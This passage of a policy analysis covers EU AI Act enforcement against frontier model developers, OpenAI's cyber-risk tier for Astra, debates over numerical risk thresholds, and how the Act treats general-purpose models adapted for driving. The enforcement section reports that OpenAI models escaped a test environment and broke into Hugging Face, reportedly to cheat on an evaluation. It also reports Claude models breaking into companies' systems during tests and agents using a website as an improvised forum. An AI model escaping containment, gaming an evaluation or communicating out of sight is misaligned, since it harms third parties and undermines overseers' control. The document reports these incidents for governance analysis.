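Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold. OpenAI also attributed the slowdown to a separate security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, so the tier doesn't fully explain it. The monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity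 it covered.

OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. Its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and described stronger protections. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encryption of stored copies of the model among them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, only a group of testers would initially be able to use the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities. The Critical tier therefore slowed development and changed the terms of release but did not prevent the model's release.

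The public part of this process looks much like what the Code requires. OpenAI (2026) also published a system card, a public report on the model's risks and tests. On 29 September it added an appendix about Dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. The Code requires an updated model report when a new use materially undermines the original justification. But OpenAI's August announcements do not mention the Code, and the framework it gave the AI Office may differ from the public one.

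The public framework would fall short of the Code in at least two respects. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the April 2025 version didn't yet specify how OpenAI would respond to Critical capabilities, whereas the Code requires an outline of the safeguards for every tier. OpenAI also handles persuasion outside this framework, so it needs tiers elsewhere for harmful manipulation, which is one of the Code's four compulsory risks.

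### Google's comparison with other models

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers manipulation, though Google calls that tier exploratory. A model reaches the critical level for cyber risk if it can help with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The definition gives no figure for "severe". Google also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to warn it that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If a model reaches that level, Google needs a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) before a normal public release.

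When Google decides what is acceptable, it may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If a rival's model is equally capable and has few safeguards, releasing another one probably adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but it works badly as a rule for a whole industry. If ten companies release equally dangerous models, each can correctly argue that its model adds little risk to that of the other nine, even when the total risk is far too high.

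### Whether the Code could have set a number

A numerical limit would have settled in advance how much risk is too much. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, gives the example that a model must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the probability that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. Anderljung later became one of the vice-chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter.

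The best argument for such a limit is that companies already decide, without admitting it, how much risk is acceptable. A company that sets its cyber tier at breaking into half of 40 networks must believe that a model that breaks into a third of them is safe enough to release with weaker safeguards. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk "forces people to decide how much risk they will accept", and suggests that tiers could reflect the expected harm from a system. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) similarly proposes that companies first decide how much risk they tolerate, preferably in numbers, and then work out which capabilities and safeguards fit that tolerance.

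Sceptics reply that nobody can estimate these risks well enough. Suppose the limit were a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a model enables a biological attack with at least 1,000 deaths. A company could estimate that chance by multiplying three figures: the number of groups that try each year, the share that get past the safeguards, and the amount by which the model raises each group's chance of success. An optimist might choose 1, 1% and 0.1%, which gives a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, a hundredth of the limit. A pessimist might choose 20, 20% and 2%, which gives about 8%, or 80 times the limit. No test of the model could establish how many groups will try.

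The historical record doesn't help much either. Even if no such attack has happened in the four years since ChatGPT's release, the formula for deaths in a shuttle fleet gives a 95% upper confidence bound of ln(20)/4, or about 0.75 attacks a year. Google acknowledges that its own assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

Supporters of numerical estimates can answer that a capability tier only hides this uncertainty, because the choice of tier depends on the same guesses about attackers and safeguards. They can add that a regulator could require companies to publish the whole range of estimates and judge the companies by its upper end. Sceptics can reasonably reply that a company that needs a low figure will find experts to provide one, and that a regulator that insisted on the most pessimistic estimate could ban almost anything. The AI Office also can't check a guess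 about the number of terrorists by repeating it, as it can with a test on 40 networks.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung take a position between the two camps. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They also think regulators should eventually define the risk thresholds, because how much danger the public has to accept isn't a technical question. The Code follows the first recommendation only loosely, since a company may base its tiers on a purely qualitative estimate, and it leaves risk thresholds defined by regulators for later.

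Little in the drafts suggests that a numerical limit was close. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had no key performance indicators, and its drafters ruled them out for the final version. Such indicators would have measured how well companies carried out their commitments, not how dangerous their models were. A template by the evaluation organisation METR, which draws mainly on the third draft, begins with "known unacceptable risks". The final text requires a tier that the model hasn't reached, but that tier isn't necessarily unacceptable. If the template reflects the draft accurately, the drafters made the rule more flexible, because a company can now pass one tier after another as long as it defines the next one and can justify its safeguards.

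A binding limit for all systemic risks was probably not possible in 2025. Damage to democracy or fundamental rights has no agreed unit, and estimates for biological weapons are too easy to manipulate. But the drafters could have set an indicative figure for deaths or economic damage, as the footnote for driverless vehicles shows. Even without a limit, they could also have required every company to state its estimate as a range of numbers. The AI Office could then have compared companies and seen whose forecasts were inaccurate, which it can't do if one company writes "moderate" and another "unlikely".

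### Who has signed, and what the Code is worth

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model with systemic risk. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign and, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

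Signing the Code makes compliance easier to show but doesn't guarantee it. Samwald and colleagues write that following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Article 55 gives a presumption of conformity, which has a stronger legal effect, only to companies that meet European harmonised standards. Companies can rely on the Code only until such a standard exists.

Meta has the same four duties as OpenAI, but because it hasn't signed the Code, it has to "demonstrate compliance through other means" (European Commission, *General FAQ*). Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025) reports that companies that don't sign lose the legal certainty that signatories get. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a gap analysis, which compares the company's own measures with those in the Code. If Meta used no capability tiers, for instance,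 it would have to explain how its alternative identified unacceptable risks at least as reliably. The Code therefore influences even companies that reject it, because the Commission will compare their measures with it.

The Act's original Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to approve a code of practice by an implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union", a power that PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance* described in 2025. The Digital Omnibus removed this power in July 2026. The Commission must now assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission must publish its assessment and keep monitoring whether the code achieves its objectives.

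The change matters less than it might seem. The Commission and the Board had already confirmed that the Code was adequate, and the Commission's description of it as a "voluntary tool" fits the new text. General validity would probably not have bound Meta anyway, because EU data protection law uses the same phrase for codes of conduct that companies can choose whether to join.

The Commission can still impose common rules for the duties in Article 55 by an implementing act, because the Omnibus did not change Article 56(9). Now that the Code is finished, the Commission would first have to find it inadequate, reversing its own assessment. It could conceivably set a binding numerical limit on systemic risk this way, but it would also have to solve the estimation problem that the drafters avoided.

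## The first months of enforcement against model developers

The Commission gained the power to enforce model developers' duties on 2 August 2026, a year after those duties began to apply. Shortly before that date, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office can exercise four powers on the Commission's behalf, and they become more severe from one article to the next. So far it has publicly used only the mildest.

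| Article | Power | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Requests to more than 30 companies in August, and to OpenAI and Anthropic in October |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | None |
| 93 | Require measures, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | None |
| 101 | Fine the developer | None |

If a company ignores a request for information, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not answering, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to a fine. If the AI Office asked a developer how often its model broke into the 40 simulated networks, and the developer left out the runs in which the model had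 the best tools, the developer could face a fine for that answer even if the model met every rule.

The AI Office can evaluate a model under Article 92 if the information it has received is insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, issues a formal alert about a systemic risk. The Office can appoint experts from the panel and demand access to the model, including its source code. It could then run the model against the 40 networks with its own tools and check whether the model breaks into more of them than the developer reported.

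Article 93 allows the Commission to require changes to a model or have it taken off the market (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but a recall would achieve much less for a model whose parameters anyone can download, because nobody can collect the copies.

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of it. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that refusing a request or blocking an evaluation is enough for a fine. According to WSGR Data Advisor, models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have a transition period,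 so developers have to check which of their models the duties cover now.

### Who had to report the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that they did it to cheat on the evaluation. According to Tech Policy Press, experts saw two familiar risks in the incident: loss of control and the use of models for cyberattacks. Both are among the four risks that every signatory of the Code of Practice must consider. A few days later, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

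As the models' provider, OpenAI had to report a serious incident to the AI Office "without undue delay". Under the Code, that means within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The duty already applied in July, but the Commission could not yet impose fines.

Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's rapporteurs (lead negotiators) for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

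On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents "before they become public", according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Benifei therefore seems to have been wrong about the Commission, though members of Parliament may well have found out from the blog post. The officials didn't give dates, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI met the five-day deadline.

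A later case better supports Benifei's concern. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws. OpenAI had also not reported an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

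Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on how bad an incident has to be to count as "serious", which the Act leaves rather unclear. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty narrowly. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The shuttle's maker has an easier decision, because it must report any collision in which an airbag goes off. A model developer first has to judge whether its own incident was serious, and if it decides it wasn't, the AI Office may never hear of it.

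The AI Office has therefore opened other channels. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists a secure tool for whistleblowers, a complaint tool for the public and a channel for companies that build on someone else's model. An employee who thought OpenAI should have reported the RubyGems incident could now tell the AI Office directly.

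### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, notes that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than that suggests (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

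Most of the requests seem to have concerned copyright. Euractiv reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Commission approached developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

The Commission sent the safety questions to some developers of the "most advanced" models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name them. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients, but the Commission has not published a list. Virkkunen said some providers got no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

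According to Euractiv, the Commission wanted to know:

- how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

Virkkunen later said that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their duties under Article 55. Virkkunen did not name how much risk a company accepts as a topic, though the Article 55 questions may cover this. Each company sets its own criteria for accepting risk, so the AI Office would have to ask about them if it wanted to compare them.

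### From questions to a possible investigation

The Commission then turned to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's account of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). By 9 October the Commission had formally requested information from both companies, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported.

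*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes questions to the two companies, probably from the same requests. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. These questions are more useful than a general request for documents, because the AI Office can compare the number of incidents with the number reported to it.

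On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after enforcement began, the Commission had therefore opened no formal investigation, and there was no publicly known evaluation or fine.

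### Does the Act cover a model during testing?

A formal case would face a difficult legal question. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A legal commentary reposted by Huxiu argues that developers' duties depend on a model being placed on the market, so a dangerous model that a company never sells could fall outside them. Constantin reports that lawyers raised a similar objection to the Commission's requests in October.

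Other provisions of the Act suggest that it applies to models before they are placed on the market. Developers often have to notify the Commission of a model before they start training it, and Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development. These provisions would make little sense if the Act applied only once a model was on the market.

One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on sale in the EU at the time, the exclusion for models not yet on the market might not cover it. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is probably more promising, because the Commission would not have to show that the Act regulates the test itself. It could use the incident as evidence that a company with models on the EU market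 had assessed their risks badly.

If the lawyers' objection succeeds, the gap would be serious. Developers often switch off some safeguards to test what a model can do, so the model may be more dangerous during testing than after release.

### Staff and resources

In July, just before enforcement began, Stan reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people. Earlier in the year, Agence Europe had reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Even if those 40 did nothing but examine the 33 models that Epoch AI has identified above the compute threshold, there would be only about one person per model. They also have to read incident reports and answer companies' questions.

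As part of its response, the Commission announced 38 additional staff for the AI Office on 31 July, according to McNeil (2026) in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. It also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser to help with testing and evaluation. McNeil adds that the Commission reserves the right to interview companies' employees during investigations.

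Asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce the rules, Commissioner Virkkunen pointed to support from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Virkkunen added that from August companies would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models. These powers mean that a small team no longer has to persuade companies to cooperate, but they don't give it more people to study what the companies send.

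In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called for full enforcement. They want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify what companies report about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. The second demand is probably more important, because a larger fine would not help the AI Office discover that a developer had tested its model badly.

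### Evaluating a model before its release

A company can release a model without the AI Office's approval, whereas the shuttle needs approval from the vehicle authority before it can be sold. The AI Office therefore works mainly from the documents companies send it and the incidents it hears about.

The Act does not require an evaluation before each model release. Stan wrote in August that the Commission can evaluate models before release under Article 92, although a company could invoke the research exemption to contest this. Such an evaluation could lead to restrictions under Article 93. The Commission does not appear to have used Article 92 before any release so far.

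Developers have voluntarily given the Commission access to new models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had done so for one new model before the enforcement powers began. Anthropic was slower with its Mythos model, and a Commission spokesperson said that from August the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed" access to it. Anthropic shared Mythos in June, after months of requests, according to Stan. The approaching enforcement powers may have helped persuade Anthropic, but the access was not part of an evaluation under Article 92.

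Time is another obstacle. If the AI Office justifies an evaluation on the ground that a company's information is insufficient, it first has to request the information, wait for the reply and assess it. Eight weeks after the October requests became public, it was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might have reached its Critical tier. An alert from the Scientific Panel would be faster, because the AI Office would not first have to find the company's information insufficient, but the panel would need to know enough about an unreleased model to issue one.

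## A general-purpose model that drives a car

The shuttle and the large model have so far been separate products with separate regulators. But some companies have recently started building driving systems from vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text. Software that comes from a general-purpose model can therefore drive a vehicle, and both regimes may then apply.

### Driving systems that started as general models

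Waymo, the robotaxi company that belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, presented a research model called EMMA that used Google's Gemini to turn sensor data directly into a planned path (Waymo, 2024). Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) described Gemini's role in the company's main system. One part of that system combines camera, laser and radar data for quick reactions. Another, the "Driving VLM", is a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Gemini and fine-tuned on its own driving data. If a vehicle is burning ahead but the lane next to it is clear, the first part may find enough space to pass, while the Driving VLM can prompt the car to turn around.

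These models are too big to run in a car. Waymo uses them as "teachers" and distils them into smaller "students" that do the driving, and a separate layer in the car checks each path a student proposes. Waymo doesn't disclose the size of the models or the computation used to train them. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports more than 170 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of 2025. Waymo had been driving for years before it described the Gemini-trained part, so that figure isn't a safety record for that part.

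NVIDIA offers its models to other companies. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) describes a model with 34 billion parameters, trained on about 115,000 hours of driving video. Most of the parameters come from NVIDIA's more general Cosmos 3 model, and a small added part plans the vehicle's path for the next 6.4 seconds. The model can also explain its decisions in words. In NVIDIA's test, the model needed about 76 GB of memory, more than the 64 GB in the in-car computer. NVIDIA intends that computer for smaller models trained to imitate this one.

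NVIDIA (2026) reports that an earlier version with 10 billion parameters has driven a test car in a city, taking 99 milliseconds per decision, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. Developers had downloaded the Alpamayo models more than 600,000 times by August 2026, but NVIDIA warns against treating downloads as deployment. NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

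Broad knowledge seems to help with rare events, which is a good reason to start from a general model. On NVIDIA's own test of reasoning about unusual traffic situations, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which isn't a driving model, scored 0.502, while Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433 (NVIDIA's figures). Alpamayo 2 Super did come first among 37 models on LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes by the British company Wayve. However, a model that reasons well in words can still steer badly.

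### Two numbers that decide who has duties

The European Commission normally considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission first proposed 10^22, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, and raised the figure after a consultation. The criterion is only indicative, so a model that meets it but can do only a narrow set of tasks is not general-purpose, and an unusually versatile model can qualify without meeting it.

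The other number applies to companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model. Such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as training the original did.

Neither number is in the AI Act, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. Applied to vehicles, they give these results:

| | Model that only drives | General-purpose model adapted for driving | Model above 10^25 that talks and drives |
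|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose? | No | The original is, the adapted version may not be | Yes, and presumed to have high-impact capabilities |
| Provider of the general-purpose model | None | The original developer, unless a carmaker modifies the model heavily | The developer |
| AI Act duties for the model | None | Article 53 | Articles 53 and 55 |
| Law for the driving system | Vehicle law | Vehicle law | Vehicle law |
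| Least settled point | Whether written explanations make it general | Whether a narrower version is still the same model | Whether talking and driving form one system |

### A model that can do nothing else

Suppose the shuttle's maker trains a model that turns camera images into steering and braking commands. Even if training takes 10^24 operations, the model doesn't meet the Commission's criterion, because it can't generate language, images or video. The Commission reaches the same conclusion about a chess model trained with that much computation. More computation wouldn't change this, because the 10^25 presumption applies only to general-purpose models. The Act's model rules therefore don't apply, and vehicle law governs the shuttle and everything in it.

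A driving model is harder to classify if it also generates text to explain its driving, such as a statement that it is slowing down because a cyclist may swerve. The closest example in the guidelines is a model that only transcribes speech. That model produces text and may have taken 10^24 operations to train, but it isn't general-purpose because it does one narrow job. A driving model that can write only about the traffic around it probably isn't general-purpose either.

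Alpamayo 2 Super plans paths, answers questions about a scene, marks objects in images and labels training data. All of these tasks concern driving, so the model on its own is probably too narrow to count as a general-purpose AI model under the Act. This is an interpretation, and no court or authority appears to have decided such a case.

### A general-purpose model adapted for driving

Cosmos 3, the model underneath Alpamayo 2 Super, is easier to classify. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a version with 64 billion parameters that generates text, images, video, sound and movement commands for robots and vehicles. Its training data for generation include about 1.1 billion images and videos. If the model uses half its parameters for each token, its training compute could stay below 10^23 floating-point operations only if the images and videos averaged fewer than about 470 tokens each. Videos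 normally take far more, so Cosmos 3 is almost certainly a general-purpose model, and NVIDIA is its provider.

The Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after the main training run as part of that model's lifecycle. On that view, Alpamayo 2 Super is a later stage of Cosmos 3, and NVIDIA's duties for Cosmos 3 cover it even if it would be too narrow to count as a general-purpose model on its own. But the Commission doesn't discuss a later stage that can do much less than the original, so this too is uncertain.

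A carmaker that adapts another company's model has to look at the one-third criterion. Suppose the original has 32 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10^24 operations. The carmaker trains it further on a billion driving images of 500 tokens each:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^11) = 9.6 × 10^22

This is 2.5% of the original computation. The carmaker would have to go through all the images 14 times to exceed a third, so the original developer remains the only provider.

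The result is different if the carmaker doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, the Commission then replaces the limit with a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22. The same further training is almost three times this limit, so the carmaker becomes a provider only because it has less information. Its extra duties would be fairly light, since they cover only the modification. It would have to document its changes, summarise the data it added and have a copyright policy for those data.

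Even then, the carmaker may not count as the provider of a general-purpose model if the further training left a model that can only drive, because that model would no longer be general-purpose. The guidelines don't address modifications that remove a model's generality.

Distillation will often also leave the model in the car outside the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, because the student model may be able only to drive, even though its teacher can do much more. The rules would still cover the teacher.

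The Act may apply to the teacher even if it never leaves its developer's data centre. The Commission considers a model to be on the EU market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. Training the software that drives a robotaxi seems essential to the robotaxi service. A company that brought its robotaxis to the EU would therefore probably have duties for a general-purpose teacher that it kept in the United States.

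Several companies can contribute to the model that drives a car. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) is built on the company's Cosmos-Reason2. *Cosmos-Reason2* lists Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as the base of the 8-billion-parameter version. If a European carmaker distils its own student model from Alpamayo 1.5, the knowledge in the car comes from Alibaba, NVIDIA and the carmaker. Alibaba would be the provider of the general-purpose model, unless NVIDIA modified it using more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

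A developer can also clearly exclude its model from the EU market. If a carmaker still builds that model into cars it sells in the EU, the Commission considers the carmaker the model's provider. The carmaker would then have to document the model despite not having trained it.

### One model that talks and drives

Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, drives the shuttle as well as answering passengers' questions. No such vehicle appears to be on sale. At two bytes per parameter, the model would need 800 GB of memory, more than 12 times what NVIDIA's in-car computer has.

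Under the Act, the developer has to meet Articles 53 and 55, because the rules for a general-purpose model continue to apply when it becomes part of a system. The shuttle still needs approval as a vehicle. A carmaker that adapted the model would become a provider with its own Article 55 duties only if it used more than 1.2 × 10^25 operations to do so, which is a very large amount for fine-tuning.

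If one company makes both the model and the shuttle, the AI Office supervises the model and the vehicle authorities supervise the driving system. Article 75(1), which the European Union amended in July 2026, gives the AI Office exclusive competence over systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. But the article makes an exception for "AI systems related to products covered by" the laws in Annex I, which include vehicle law. Google and Waymo both belong to Alphabet, so without this exception the AI Office would have exclusive competence over a Waymo driving system built on Gemini.

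The exception changes little for the driving system, because Article 75 is not among the few articles that Article 2(2) applies to it. It could matter more for a separate chatbot in the cabin, whose provider has to tell passengers that they are talking to a machine. A national authority enforces this duty if the chatbot is "related to" a vehicle, a term the amendment doesn't define. Otherwise the AI Office enforces it, provided the chatbot and its model come from the same group.

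It is also unclear whether the chatbot and the driving function form one system. If they do, the whole system is high-risk, and Article 2(2) removes the duty to tell passengers that they are talking to a machine. A company could then avoid this duty by combining its chatbot with the driving function. A court would probably reject this result and treat the chatbot as a separate system, even though both functions use the same model.

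### What a vehicle maker can ask of its supplier

A company that builds an AI-controlled medical device on someone else's model will be able to rely on Article 25(4) from August 2028. The supplier must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help it will provide so that the device maker can comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

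The shuttle's maker has no such right, because Article 25, which places the duty on suppliers, is not among the articles that Article 2(2) applies to vehicles. The 2026 amendment to Article 25(2) requires the original provider of a system that someone else turns into a high-risk one to disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, but it doesn't help the shuttle's maker because it is part of the same excluded article.

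Even if Article 25(4) did apply, it would achieve little. It requires suppliers to help with obligations under the AI Act, and the shuttle's maker has hardly any. The maker needs help complying with vehicle law, for example evidence of how the model behaves when low sun blinds a camera.

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to supply information and documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their AI systems. This duty should also benefit vehicle makers, because Article 2(2) limits the rules for high-risk systems, while Article 53 regulates models. No court has confirmed this, but it fits the Act's principle that the rules for models still apply when a model is built into a system. The vehicle maker would receive documents, but not necessarily access to the model for testing or help from the provider's engineers.

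A carmaker may not be entitled even to this documentation if the model is free and open-source, because providers of such models don't have to supply it unless the model has systemic risk. NVIDIA released Alpamayo 2 Super under a licence that allows commercial use, modification and redistribution (NVIDIA). The exemption would apply if the model counts as a general-purpose model without systemic risk and NVIDIA meets the other conditions, such as not charging for it. A medical device maker using the model could still demand an agreement with NVIDIA under Article 25(4), but a carmaker using it would have no right to either the agreement or the documentation.

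The carmaker could at least download the model and test it, often more thoroughly than it could test a closed one. But NVIDIA keeps the 115,000 hours of training video private, though it has published a separate dataset of 1,700 hours. If the private video showed very few wheelchair users, the carmaker would have to discover any resulting weakness through its own tests.

Vehicle law partly remedies this, because the approval authority audits how a maker manages its suppliers, which gives the maker a reason to demand information by contract. A large carmaker can probably get that information from NVIDIA, but a small shuttle company that downloaded the model for free may find nobody willing to sign such a contract.

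### Where duties overlap

If a shuttle kills a pedestrian while a general-purpose model is driving it, the shuttle's maker may have to report the death to the vehicle authorities and the Commission, and the model's developer may have to report it to the AI Office. This overlap is tolerable because the vehicle authority needs to know whether the shuttle is safe, while the AI Office needs to know whether the model could cause similar harm elsewhere.

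Updates could cause more trouble. Suppose the AI Office finds the model too helpful to hackers, and the developer retrains it. Retraining can change other behaviour too, so the shuttle's maker has to check that the new version still brakes for cyclists. If the check takes three months, the maker will want to keep the old version on the road during that time, while the AI Office will want it withdrawn. Neither the Act nor vehicle law appears to settle which of them should prevail. A separate, fixed copy of the model would avoid the conflict if it could do nothing but drive, which is another practical reason to use a distilled student.

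### A fault shared by several makers

The most important gap concerns models that several makers use. Suppose five shuttle companies train their students from the same open model, and all five students inherit a weakness, say with cyclists who carry large boxes, that causes one additional death per 10 million hours of driving. Each company has 1,500 vehicles that drive 10 hours a day, so each fleet drives about 5.5 million hours a year. The weakness will cause an average of 0.55 deaths a year in each fleet, and there is an 89% chance that any one fleet has at most one. An authority that sees a single death can't distinguish the weakness from bad luck. The average across all five fleets is 2.7 deaths a year, and an investigator who compared them would have a much better chance of noticing that the deaths involved cyclists carrying large boxes.

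The Commission is the natural body to make that comparison, since it also receives reports of serious collisions. But it would have to know that the five types of shuttle share a teacher model. The AI Office may not be able to help, because the teacher model's developer has no duty under Article 55 to report the deaths if that model has no systemic risk.

Even a developer with Article 55 duties might leave the weakness out of its risk assessment. The danger spreads at scale along the value chain, as the Act's definition of systemic risk requires. But the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, and failing to recognise a cyclist is a lack of capability. A reasonable but untested counterargument is that carmakers only trust the model with driving because it is so capable.

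The same problem can arise within one company. Waymo uses its Foundation Model for the software that drives, the simulator that tests it and the "Critic" that looks for mistakes. Waymo (2026) also describes a simulator built on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind, which lets it test events that would be hard to film, such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. But if the driving software and the Critic share a blind spot, the Critic may miss the driving software's mistakes. Waymo's separate safety layer in the car and its record on real roads reduce this danger, since neither depends entirely on the shared model.

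A simple disclosure rule in vehicle law could deal with much of the shared-fault problem. The Commission could require makers to name, in the information document for approval, every model from which they trained their driving software. If one maker found a weakness, the authorities would know which other vehicles to check.

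## How the negotiations produced two regimes

If five shuttle fleets inherit a weakness from one model, it is hard to spot because vehicle law covers the shuttles and the AI Act covers the model. This division emerged in stages. The European Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, left vehicles to vehicle law, and that part hardly changed afterwards. It had no rules for general-purpose models. Such rules were added later, changed with almost every draft, and took their final shape within a few days in December 2023.

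| Date | Vehicles | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021: Commission's proposal | Article 2(2) leaves them to vehicle law | No duties |
| August 2022: Regulation 2022/1426 | Rules for approving an ADS, with 10^-7 in a footnote | Not covered |
| December 2022: Council's position | Still left to vehicle law | Articles 4a to 4c: some high-risk requirements, details to follow |
| June 2023: Parliament's position | Still left to vehicle law | Article 28b: duties for every foundation model |
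| December 2023: political agreement | Still left to vehicle law | Article 52a: presumption above 10^25 operations |
| June 2024: final Act | Articles 2(2), 107 and 109 | Articles 51 to 56 |

### Drafts before ChatGPT

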